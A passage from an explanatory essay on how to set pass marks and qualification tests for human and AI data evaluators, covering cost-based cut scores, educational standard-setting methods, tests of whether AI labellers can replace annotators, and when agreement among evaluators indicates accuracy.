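A simpler version has two stages. In *Setting Cut-Scores*, Ricker (2006) suggests leaving a gap of one standard error around the pass mark and retesting anyone who falls inside it, but doubts that this is often feasible. On a 31-question test with a pass mark near 27, one standard error is about two questions. Candidates with 26 or 27 matches would answer more questions, and everyone else would get a decision at once.

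Gold items mixed into ordinary work can continue the test after hiring, but they accumulate slowly. At the 2% rate in the study of Bangladesh's July uprising, a worker has to label 5,000 comments to answer 100 gold items. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived a rule of thumb that the number of gold items should be roughly the square root of the number of items a worker labels, or about 20 for someone who labels 400. They wanted to estimate quantities such as prices as accurately as possible, and used the gold items to correct each worker's bias. Beyond a certain point, another gold item improves the correction so little that the worker's time is better spent on an item whose answer is unknown.

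The square-root rule may give a project enough gold items to adjust its data but too few to decide which workers to dismiss. On 20 yes-or-no items with a pass mark of 17, for example, a weak candidate has a 41% chance of passing.

### Setting the pass mark from costs

The more harm weak candidates would do, the fewer of them a test should let through. Zieky and Perie describe a rule from statistical decision theory for setting the pass mark. If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the pass mark should be the score at which half of the candidates are qualified. That share should rise to 67% if a false pass is twice as bad, and to 75% if it is three times as bad.

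The share of people at each score who are qualified depends on who applied. Suppose half the people who take the 31-question test are good and half are weak, with the same long-run rates as before. A good candidate is 1.5 times as likely as a weak one to score exactly 27, so 60% of the people with that score are good. At 26 the share is 40%, and at 28 it is 77%. If passing a weak candidate is as bad as failing a good one, the pass mark should be 27. If it is twice as bad, the pass mark should be 28.

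We can check this by counting mistakes. With a pass mark of 27, about 11 weak candidates pass and 10 good ones fail. With 28, about 5 weak candidates pass and 19 good ones fail. The total rises from 21 mistakes to 24, but if each false pass counts double, the weighted total falls from about 33 to 30.

The same calculation for other pools gives quite different pass marks:

| Share of good candidates | Errors equally bad | False pass twice as bad | False pass three times as bad |
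|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 50% | 27 | 28 | 28 |
| 20% | 29 | 30 | 30 |

If only 20 of the 100 applicants are good and the mark stays at 27, about 18 weak candidates and 16 good ones pass, so more than half of the people hired are weak. An open call on a crowdsourcing site may produce a pool like this. Invited specialists are probably closer to the top row. Copying a pass mark from another project is therefore risky even when the test is identical.

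The higher marks in the bottom row fail more of the good candidates. A mark of 29 would fail 61% of them, so an employer who needs 16 good candidates would have to test far more people. A longer test would work better, and 100 items, which is often enough for the replacement tests in the next section, would separate the two groups fairly well.

Real candidates don't fall into two types, and few developers could say exactly how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. To find out, Zieky and Perie suggest that a developer imagine 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and decide whether to pass them all or fail them all. A developer who would fail them then considers a group with 70 qualified people, and keeps adjusting the number until the choice is too close to make. The pass mark goes at the score where that share of candidates is qualified. If a model will copy the evaluators' labels across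 a whole dataset, even 80 qualified people out of 100 might be too few to pass the group.

### How educational testing sets cut scores

Examiners in schools and professions have long faced the same problem and developed formal methods for choosing a pass mark, or *cut score*. The best known is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines 100 borderline candidates, people who are only just good enough, and estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's percentages is the score a borderline candidate should get, and the average across judges is the cut score. For example, a judge who expects 95% of borderline candidates to answer each of 20 easy questions correctly, and 65% to answer each of 11 hard ones correctly, arrives at 19 + 7.15, or about 26 out of 31. Zieky and Perie recommend a panel of 10 to 15 judges.

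The evidence on whether people can make such estimates is mixed, and one critic called the task nearly impossible. Ricker describes a 1999 study by Goodwin in which judges' estimates differed from borderline candidates' actual results by only 0.03 on average. In a 1998 study by Impara and Plake, judges were not very good at predicting how candidates in general would do, and were worse with borderline candidates.

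Discussion and data on how real candidates performed bring the judges' estimates closer together. Ricker worries that their agreement may then no longer reflect what each judge believes. Still, panels that examined the same questions in different years produced similar estimates, so the method seems fairly consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

The *contrasting groups* method uses real test takers instead of imagined ones. Judges who don't know the test scores sort people into qualified and unqualified groups, based on their actual work. The examiner then calculates the share who are qualified at each score, smooths out random variation, and sets the pass mark where this share reaches 50%, 67% or another level, depending on how serious it is to pass an unqualified person or fail a qualified one. Zieky and Perie think this method has the strongest theoretical basis and is the only one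 that lets an examiner estimate how often each kind of error occurs. They see its main drawback as the difficulty of getting judgements from people with enough training. It also needs a lot of data, since they suggest having at least 100 people in each group.

The method used to set the pass mark may matter less than the length of the test. Ricker reports that when Woehr and colleagues compared seven methods in 1991, the pass marks differed by no more than the test's standard error. However, the methods based on judging a test's content, including Angoff's, led to more wrong decisions about who should pass.

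### What these methods would require for AI evaluators

Angoff's method would be easy for an AI developer to try, because it needs no data from candidates. But the judges would have to know what a barely adequate evaluator is like, and researchers who have only worked with each other may not. The researchers may also have written the answer key. Zieky and Perie warn that questions seem easier to judges who can see the answers, which pushes the cut score up. They suggest having the judges take the test before seeing the answers, which is impossible for people who already know the key. A developer could use experienced annotators and their supervisors as judges instead.

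Contrasting groups would provide much better evidence. A developer would admit people who scored above and below the usual pass mark to a paid trial. After a few weeks, reviewers who had not seen the scores would examine a sample of each person's labels and decide whether the work was good enough. The sample would have to be fairly large, because a review of 31 labels would be no less affected by chance than the original test was.

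OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors was far too small for this, and so are most of the academic projects described earlier. Anthropic's feedback platforms, with roughly 50,000 workers, are easily large enough, and a vendor that tests candidates for many clients could pool the candidates' results. Zieky and Perie advise choosing people evenly from the range where the cut score might lie, so a developer wouldn't need to hire anyone who had scored very badly.

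The hardest requirement is deciding what makes an evaluator's work good enough. If the reviewers who wrote the answer key judge that work just by whether it matches the labels they would have given, the study will show only that evaluators who agreed with them on the test kept agreeing with them at work.

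## Should the bar depend on how well the experts agree with each other?

A pass mark of 0.75 means little until we know how well the existing evaluators agree with one another. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for 20 datasets of human labels. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.01, when people chose the more natural of two synthetic voices, to 0.90, when they rated how much loneliness a text expressed. In 17 of the 20, alpha was below the 0.75 that Hao and colleagues required of their annotators.

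On a hard task, even a perfect candidate can fail a fixed cutoff. Suppose each expert gives the true label with probability r and otherwise guesses, choosing labels in proportion to how common they are. Two such experts will have a chance-corrected agreement of about r². On MultiPref, a dataset of graded preferences between AI responses, agreement between people was 0.28, which corresponds to an r of 0.53. A candidate who always knew the true label would have an agreement of only 0.53 with any one of these people, and would fail the cutoff of 0.65 that the Bangladesh study used.

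The same cutoff is too lenient on an easy task. People who judged how well captions described photographs agreed with each other at 0.87. A candidate who agreed with them at 0.65 would pass, despite disagreeing with them 2.7 times as much as they disagreed with each other.

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) calls absolute thresholds unreasonable for crowdsourced labels, especially on subjective topics. It reports typical agreement values of 0.3 to 0.5 for judgements of user satisfaction or preference. An alternative is to require candidates to do about as well as the experts, but this comparison is easy to get wrong.

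### Why an averaged answer key flatters the candidate

The kappa between two experts is too low a bar for candidates when the answer key is the average of those experts' scores. Averaging cancels some of the experts' individual errors, which makes the key easier to agree with than either expert.

In *What Users Cannot See*, by Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), two clinically trained annotators scored 60 chatbot replies to people who had written about their troubles on Reddit. One score, "Endorse", measured how far a reply agreed with the writer's interpretation of events. The two experts' weighted kappa for "Endorse" was 0.40. Two AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. Chi and colleagues warn that these figures do not show that the models outperformed the experts.

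We can estimate what a third expert would have scored. If two experts' scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, an equally good third expert should correlate with their average at about

r × √(2 / (1 + r))

Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when raters use the scale in similar ways, so if the two experts correlate at 0.40, a third expert would be expected to score about 0.48. Both models scored higher. But with only 60 replies, the confidence interval for the experts' kappa ran from 0.04 to 0.64. If their true agreement was 0.60, a third expert would be expected to score 0.67, higher than either model.

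The problem is more obvious with untrained raters. Their average scores had a kappa of 0.41 with the experts' average, slightly above the agreement between the experts. Yet individual untrained raters barely agreed with one another, and their majority vote detected only 60% of the instances of endorsement that both experts had marked.

### Holding out one expert at a time

A *leave-one-out comparison* is fairer. Suppose experts A, B, C and D have all labelled the same items. The tester sets A aside and measures how well A and the candidate each agree with B, C and D. The tester then repeats this with B set aside, then C, then D. In each comparison, the candidate and the expert are scored against the same answer key, which neither helped to write.

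Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test of whether an AI model can replace human annotators, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The tester holds out one expert and, for each item, calculates the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as the model and the share who gave the same label as the held-out expert. Whichever has the higher share did better on that item, and a tie counts for both.

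For example, suppose that on 100 items the candidate does better than A on 10, A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The candidate then does at least as well as A on 85% of items, and A does at least as well as the candidate on 90%. The candidate is 5 percentage points behind, with a standard error of about 5 points. The candidate "wins" against A if this shortfall is significantly smaller than the margin the test allows. The shortfall is three standard errors below a margin of 20 points, so the candidate would win, but it is only one standard error below a margin of 10 points, which isn't enough.

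The tester does this for every expert, with a statistical correction for making several comparisons, and the candidate passes by winning against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models on ten datasets. Two of these datasets show how much a relative bar can differ from a fixed one. On a task with 16 categories for the relationship between two words, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label 39% of the time and passed, because pairs of human annotators agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two AI conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and failed.

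The pass on the 16-label task may be too generous. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that adding categories makes the test easier when annotators are unreliable. The candidate and the held-out annotator often both give labels that nobody else gave, and the resulting ties help the candidate. Ties also help when one label dominates. In one set of ratings of AI-written summaries, experts gave the top score 89% of the time, so a candidate who always gave it would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which has much the same purpose as stratifying a qualification test.

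A tester who adopts this method has to justify a margin instead of a particular kappa, and the choice of margin is still a matter of judgement. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

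### Swapping one label in the panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label a common set of items. Large annotation projects often don't work this way, because each worker labels a few items and then leaves. Omar and colleagues, who include Calderon, found that 11 of their 20 datasets could not meet the requirement. Their AltRA-Test needs only three or more human labels per item, and it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

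1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each item in the sample, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy this panel of labels, and replace one label per item, chosen at random, with the candidate's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed panel, and subtract the first from the second.
5. Add an allowance for a small loss of agreement.

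The tester repeats these steps several hundred times, and the candidate passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds. This is a *non-inferiority test*, meaning a test of whether a newcomer is worse than the existing evaluators by less than a stated margin. The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the all-human panel)

The mixed panel may therefore have up to 10% more disagreement than the human one. (For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks, because one label then has less influence on alpha.)

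Allowing 10% more disagreement in the mixed panel lets the candidate disagree with people up to 15% more than people disagree with each other, if it uses each label about as often as they do. The candidate's limit is higher because only two of the panel's three pairs of labels include the candidate, and the third is a pair of human labels. The table shows what this means at different levels of human agreement.

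| Agreement among people | Allowed loss | Mixed panel must exceed | Candidate's own agreement with people must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.045 | −0.09 |

These limits apply to a very long test. On a short one, a candidate has to do better to be above zero in 95% of the rounds.

Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated annotators, for whom they knew the true labels. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of candidates who were more accurate than the simulated humans passed, as did about 1% of those who were less accurate. With 100 items, 88% of the better candidates passed. When there were only two possible labels, just 82% of the better candidates passed even with 200 items, so a test of yes-or-no safety labels needs more items than a test with several categories.

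An earlier procedure, the Statistical Turing Test, which Jiaman He and others published in 2025, also puts the candidate into the panel. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces each annotator's labels in turn with the candidate's, and the candidate passes only if agreement neither falls nor rises by more than a set margin. A candidate who was noticeably more consistent than the existing annotators would fail. This makes sense for testing whether a model is distinguishable from a person, but an employer would hardly want to reject such a candidate. Showing that two things are the same also takes a lot of data. Omar and colleagues built a two-sided version of their own test, and with 200 items, candidates exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 36% of the time.

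### How AI models did

Omar and colleagues ran the AltRA-Test on 18 AI models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so they tested 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which had the models reason step by step, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed (47%).

The second figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it comes from choosing the best of several prompts after seeing the results. Some of the 24 extra passes may therefore be due to luck. A developer could avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

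Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text models passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments. A fixed cutoff would have given different results. On the photograph captions, a panel that included Gemini 3.7 Flash had an alpha of 0.85, which would meet almost any published standard, but the model failed because people alone reached 0.87. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, human agreement was 0.20, and four models passed with mixed panels whose agreement was about the same.

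Adding the model raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. This suggests that those models were more consistent than a typical annotator, but none of these tests can detect errors that a candidate shares with the whole panel.

CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, allowed a check against known answers. Omar and colleagues treated the original dataset's labels as correct. The average person was right 94% of the time. Of 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method, 9 were at least that accurate, and 8 of those passed. None of the other 36 passed. The result is impressive, but this is a favourable case for the test, because when people are nearly always right, agreeing with them is almost the same as being right. It provides much less support for using the test on tasks like rating hate speech, where there is no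 independent answer to check against.

About 100 items were often enough. Counting only models that passed with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111, although one small model needed 225. Each item needs at least three human labels, so a 100-item test requires at least 300 labels from incumbents before the first candidate starts.

### When the newcomer is a person

The method also works for people. Omar and colleagues point out that their main simulation has only a pool of annotators and one candidate, so nothing in it is specific to humans or AI models. An employer could give a human candidate the same 100 items, run the same calculation, and reuse the incumbents' labels for every candidate as long as nobody leaks them.

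The reason for allowing a margin is different for human candidates, however. Calderon and colleagues set the largest margin for experts because replacing experts saves the most money, and Omar and colleagues also justify theirs by the low cost of AI labels. A new physician costs about as much as an established one, so no saving makes up for worse work. The test still needs some margin, because without one a new physician exactly as good as the established ones would pass only about 5% of the time. Its size should depend on how much harm slightly worse labels would do and how badly the project needs more people.

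People also have to be tested one by one. A developer can test a model once and then use it for millions of labels, whereas a project that needs 40 annotators must run at least 40 tests. Each candidate has to label all the items, which takes hours of paid time. But a person who narrowly fails can get feedback and improve.

The bar can also fall over time if newcomers join the panel that sets it for later candidates. Suppose a panel has an agreement of 0.60, and people who only just meet the 15% limit gradually replace all its members. If they make errors in the way described earlier, giving the true label or guessing, agreement within the new panel will be about 0.49. A second complete replacement would reduce it to 0.34, and a third to 0.18. The allowed loss would grow at every stage because it is proportional to disagreement. This is the worst case, since most people who pass should do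 much better than the limit requires. A project can easily prevent the decline by continuing to compare candidates with the original panel's labels and agreement.

### Comparing whole groups

A candidate can match a pool of annotators on average and still match some of them poorly. Omar and colleagues therefore propose a version of their test that draws panels from one group at a time. The 123 people who rated DICES-350 fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed against every group. The other three all narrowly failed against the 22 Latinx annotators.

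Narrow failures are likely with so many tests, as on the five-part B Reader exam. If the results are independent, a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 groups gives only a 25% chance of passing in all 13. A project that requires a pass in every group should use more items, or decide in advance which groups matter most for the task.

Sometimes the newcomer is a whole team, such as a vendor's workforce in another country. Wong and colleagues developed *cross-replication reliability* to compare two pools of people who have labelled the same items. They calculate a version of kappa in which every pair of labels has one label from each pool:

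cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / disagreement expected by chance)

They applied this to about four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, which they collected from people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
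| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Judging a vendor by how well its workers agree with each other can be misleading, as the contentment result shows. Workers within each pool agreed fairly well, but the two pools tended to see contentment in different faces, and agreement between them was no better than chance.

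The last column divides cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two pools' internal agreements. This estimates how similar the pools' shared judgements are after correcting for disagreement within each pool. Cross-kappa for awe seems to be low mostly because people in both cities find awe hard to recognise. The corrected figure of 0.69 is uncertain, though, because dividing by numbers as small as 0.12 magnifies any error, and Wong and colleagues had not yet calculated confidence intervals for it.

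The normalised score can also make a careless team look good. Suppose experts agree with each other at 0.60, a vendor's workers agree with each other at 0.30, and cross-kappa is 0.40. The normalised score is 0.94, so the workers share the experts' view almost exactly. But a single worker agrees with an expert only two thirds as well as another expert would (0.40 / 0.60). Wong and colleagues suggest this second ratio as an alternative for comparing a crowd with experts, and it is better for certification if each worker will label items alone. If the project averages several workers' labels, much of the variation between workers will cancel out, and the normalised score is more relevant.

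### When the incumbents are poor

A relative bar is lower when the people who set it are less skilled. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately recruit weak annotators so that a model beats them. They also describe a version of their test for projects with only one expert, in which the candidate must match that expert better than non-experts do. This version has the same weakness. They ask researchers to publish the annotators' qualifications and how well the annotators agree with each other, so that readers can judge whether beating them means anything.

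When human agreement is very low, even a random candidate can pass the AltRA-Test. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that chose labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when agreement was below 0.05. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. This rules out random candidates, but perhaps not very weak ones. In the table of limits above, when people agree at 0.20, a candidate whose agreement with them is just over 0.08 could eventually pass. If people who agree at 0.20 give the true label 45% of the time and otherwise guess, this candidate would give the true label about 18% of the time and otherwise guess.

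The two tests also treat poor agreement in opposite ways. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin when annotators are unreliable, whereas the margin in the AltRA-Test grows as agreement falls. A wider margin is reasonable if people disagree because the question is a matter of taste, since a newcomer should have as much freedom as they do. If they disagree because they are careless or their instructions are vague, a smaller margin is more suitable, because a wider one lets in other careless people. A tester can't tell from alpha alone why people disagree.

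When labels apply a written policy, low agreement among the existing experts is usually a reason to improve the guidelines before testing anyone. In Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than those with only a short definition. A bar based on agreement in the short-definition group would have accepted candidates who would fail one based on the group with detailed guidelines.

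## When does agreement with others show that an evaluator is accurate?

A tester usually wants accurate evaluators but can only measure how well they agree with other people. For decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a response is safe or unsafe, simple algebra shows when higher agreement means higher accuracy. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* and checked it on four sets of decisions with known answers.

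### Why accurate people agree more

Suppose a candidate gives the true label with probability pᵢ, and an incumbent does so with probability p. With only two labels to choose from, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

expected agreement = pᵢ × p + (1 − pᵢ) × (1 − p)

Subtracting this from the same expression for a second candidate, j, gives

difference in expected agreement = (pⱼ − pᵢ) × (2p − 1)

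When the incumbent is right more than half the time, the factor (2p − 1) is positive, so the more accurate candidate agrees with the incumbent more often. When the incumbent is right exactly half the time, agreement carries no information about accuracy. When the incumbent is right less than half the time, the less accurate candidate agrees more often.

| Incumbent's accuracy | Agreement, 90% accurate candidate | Agreement, 70% accurate candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
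|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | −4 |

An incumbent who is only slightly better than chance still ranks candidates correctly on average, but the test has to be much longer. Separating these two candidates equally well takes about four times as many items with an 80% accurate incumbent as with a perfect answer key, and about 40 times as many with a 60% accurate incumbent.

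The incumbent's errors also limit how high the pass mark can go. On a long test, a pass mark above the incumbent's accuracy would reject even a perfect candidate, and anyone who passed would share some of the incumbent's errors.

A tester may not know whether a particular incumbent is better than chance. Kurvers and colleagues therefore average each person's agreement with everyone else in a pool. The more accurate of two people has the higher expected average, as long as the rest of the pool is right more than half the time on average. In a pool of ten people with accuracies of 55%, 60% and so on up to 100%, the best person would agree with the others 75% of the time and the worst 53%. This version needs no answer key, because a tester can compare the candidates with each other.

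The result also extends to tasks with more labels. With k labels and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the incumbent only has to be right more than 1/k of the time. The requirement is higher when evaluators tend to confuse particular pairs of labels, as they do in *HarmThoughts*.

Real people's errors are rarely independent, so Kurvers and colleagues also simulated groups of ten people whose errors were correlated to varying degrees. The link between agreement and accuracy was weaker when errors were more correlated and when there were fewer cases. When people were right more than half the time on average, the link still held in almost every simulation, failing only when there were very few cases and the correlation was at its maximum. However, the simulations assumed that errors were correlated in the same way for every person and every case, and the researchers acknowledge that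 the link can break down otherwise.

### Four checks against known answers

Kurvers and colleagues then looked for the link in existing data, where they could calculate everyone's accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Source of the true answer | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | Later cancer diagnoses | 0.56 |
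| Whether a skin lesion is melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | Tissue samples | 0.83 |
| Whether a political or economic event will happen | 90 forecasters | 94 | What happened | 0.84 |
| Which of two US cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | Census | 0.84 |

A correlation of 0.84 means about 82% of the people in the top half for agreement would also be in the top half for accuracy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At 0.56, the share is about 70%. Agreement is therefore useful evidence of a radiologist's accuracy, but it would put many radiologists in the wrong half.

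The reason the link was weaker for mammograms is unclear. The rarity of cancer may be part of it. Only 27 of the 155 women had cancer, so a radiologist could agree with colleagues on most cases while missing many cancers. Those misses would lower the radiologist's accuracy score sharply, because the measure gave equal weight to finding cancers and clearing healthy women. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the skin lesions were also harmless and the researchers measured accuracy in the same way.

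In all four datasets, accurate people resembled each other, but inaccurate people did not. The formula predicts that two people who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, while two who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%, because they mostly make mistakes on different cases.

### Selecting people from 20 or 30 cases

Kurvers and colleagues checked whether a short test can pick accurate people in advance, which a correlation across a whole dataset does not show. They drew up to 60 cases at random from each dataset and ranked people by their agreement on those cases. They then kept the top 50%, 25% or 5% and measured those people's accuracy on other cases, repeating this 1,000 times for each number of cases. The selected people were clearly more accurate than average even when the test was short and half the pool passed. The researchers conclude that 20 to 30 cases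 are enough to identify high performers reliably.

Kurvers and colleagues measured the average accuracy of the people selected, which can rise a good deal even if some weak people get through. Their result is therefore consistent with the earlier calculation that 23% of weak candidates would pass Meta's 31-question test by luck. A test of 20 to 30 items can improve a workforce without being long enough to certify each person in it. Unlike most qualification tests, theirs also compared each person with at least 39 others, so odd answers from one of them made little difference.

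Selecting people who agree can produce more accurate panels, even though varied opinions help a group correct its members' mistakes. Kurvers and colleagues formed groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Groups whose members agreed more were more accurate, mainly because their members were individually more accurate. If errors are independent, three people who are each right 90% of the time reach the right majority answer on 97% of cases, while three who are each right 60% of the time do so on 65%. Varied opinions would have to help a great deal to make up that difference.

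### Choosing judges for AI debates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected evaluators by agreement even though they had the correct answers. Their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied how people could supervise AI models that know more than they do. Supervisors in that position would have no correct answers to select evaluators with, so the researchers didn't use theirs.

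The judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they had not read, relying on arguments from AI models that had the full text. In a *debate*, two models argued for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which might be wrong.

Thirty paid workers practised for a week on 24 easier questions and saw the correct answer after each. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. Khan and colleagues then removed workers who were in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus or whose written explanations the researchers had rated as low quality, which left 21 judges. When the researchers later ranked the workers by accuracy, the order was very similar to the ranking by agreement.

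This supports the use of agreement, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The questions had clear answers, since everyone who had read the story without a time limit had answered them correctly. Judges' errors were also less likely to coincide than in ordinary annotation, where annotators who read the same AI response can all be misled by the same sentence. The platform generated separate arguments for each judge, and in consultancies some judges heard the case for the right answer while others heard the case for the wrong one.

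The rankings are also similar partly because of luck, since agreement and accuracy were calculated from the same 24 answers. A worker who made lucky guesses on those questions would score well on both measures. Kurvers and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on different cases from those they used to measure agreement.

The 21 judges later chose the right answer 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. These results don't show how much the selection helped, because the nine rejected workers did not judge those questions.

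### Cases where most people are wrong

Kurvers and colleagues found the link between agreement and accuracy only on cases where the majority was right. On the others, which they call "wicked" cases, agreement did not identify the people who had the correct answer. They mention one possible remedy, also asking people to predict how others will answer. An answer that is more popular than people predicted has a good chance of being right, even if only a minority gave it.

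A few wicked cases do little harm if they are scattered at random, but much more if they are concentrated in one category, particularly the one evaluators are supposed to find. Suppose that 10% of responses are unsafe, and that an incumbent evaluator recognises only 40% of these but labels 95% of safe responses correctly. The incumbent's overall accuracy is 89.5%, far above the 50% that the formula requires. Candidate A is much better at recognising unsafe responses, and candidate B is no better than the incumbent.

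| | Unsafe responses recognised | Safe responses recognised | Accuracy | Agreement with the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 95% | 94.5% | 85.7% |
| Candidate B | 40% | 95% | 89.5% | 86.7% |

B agrees more with the incumbent, even though A is more accurate and neither shares the incumbent's errors within a category except by chance. The formula fails because it assigns each person a single accuracy, which Kurvers and colleagues recognise as a simplification. For agreement to indicate accuracy, the incumbent has to be right more than half the time within each category. Including more unsafe responses in the test, which is usually a good idea, makes the problem worse here. If half of the items are unsafe, B's lead in agreement grows from one percentage point to five.

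Experts sometimes miss more than half of the cases in the category that matters. Of the four physicians who read the X-rays of Japanese construction workers, three found fewer than half of the irregular opacities that CT scans revealed.

### Consistency as an alternative to consensus

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed that agreement between experts is a necessary condition of expertise. If a question has one right answer, two people who disagree about it can't both be right. But agreement alone doesn't show that an evaluator is accurate, because two people who agree can both be wrong.

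Einhorn also distinguished agreement "in fact", where people reach the same decisions, from agreement "in principle", where they use the same information and weigh it the same way. Two evaluators may both flag a response about medication, one because the dose is dangerous and the other because it mentions drugs at all. They agree in fact, but will disagree about a harmless response that mentions drugs. Kurvers and colleagues could measure only agreement in fact, which is all that any test can measure if it records only labels. To assess agreement in principle, testers have to read candidates' explanations, as the supervisors in *Eye of Judgement* did.

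David Weiss and James Shanteau rejected consensus more firmly in a 2004 chapter, "The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency", mainly because people may agree on poor answers. They preferred an index they had developed from the work of the statistician William Cochran, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers or comparing a person with others. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002), which they wrote with two colleagues, proposes the index for fields that have no external standard for identifying experts.

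The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index assumes that a good judge responds differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again:

index = discrimination between items / inconsistency on repeated items

For numerical ratings, discrimination is the variance between items and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same item (strictly, the mean squares from an analysis of variance). Suppose two candidates each rate the harmfulness of three responses from 0 to 10, then rate them again later.

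| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 2, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 9, then 8 | 54.5 |
| Candidate D | 2, then 7 | 5, then 4 | 9, then 5 | 0.6 |

The two candidates gave identical ratings the first time, so an ordinary agreement test would have scored them equally. Only the repeat ratings show that D's ratings were mostly noise. Dividing one quantity by the other also prevents a candidate from scoring well by rating everything 5, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish between responses.

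The index's weakness is that a person can be consistently wrong. C might be rating the length of the responses instead of their harmfulness, and would score just as well. A low score is therefore good evidence that someone's ratings are unreliable, but a high score does not show that they are accurate.

Two experiments with known answers let us compare the index with consensus. In one, 20 students estimated sums and products under time pressure. Ranking them by closeness to the group's average answer correlated 0.70 with ranking them by accuracy, while ranking them by the index correlated 0.46. In the other, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a mark, and the correlations were 0.89 for consensus and 0.68 for the index. The samples are too small to establish that consensus is generally better. The index's result in the golf experiment is still impressive, because the index used only how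 far the ball travelled and not where the mark was.

Consensus suited both tasks because everyone was aiming at the same target and their errors largely cancelled out. If all the golfers had misjudged the distance in the same direction, their average would have been wrong, and the best golfer would have been further from that average than the others.

### Agreement that comes from context

People can also agree more because they have received the same information. Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic experts, and his colleagues pointed out in 2018 that context can raise consensus, and that this rise doesn't show that anyone has become more accurate. For example, if every fingerprint examiner on a case knows that the suspect has confessed, they may all lean towards declaring a match.

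Copying from a shared source can raise evaluators' agreement without making them more accurate, and the increase can be large enough to matter in an agreement test. Two evaluators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of items. Suppose both can see an automated safety rating that is also right 80% of the time, and each copies it on a random half of the items. Their agreement rises to 76% but their accuracy is still 80%, so a tester who saw only the agreement rate would wrongly think they had improved.

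If the incumbents knew which company's model wrote each response when they set the reference labels, and candidates know it too, the two groups may agree partly because they share an opinion of the company. This is another reason to hide the model's identity from candidates, as well as the answer key.

### Panels of forecasters

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) provides the evidence that seems hardest to reconcile with the findings of Kurvers and colleagues. Cooke analysed 40 panels, totalling 698 experts, who had estimated 586 quantities in their own fields whose true values became known. For each quantity, an expert gave a central estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

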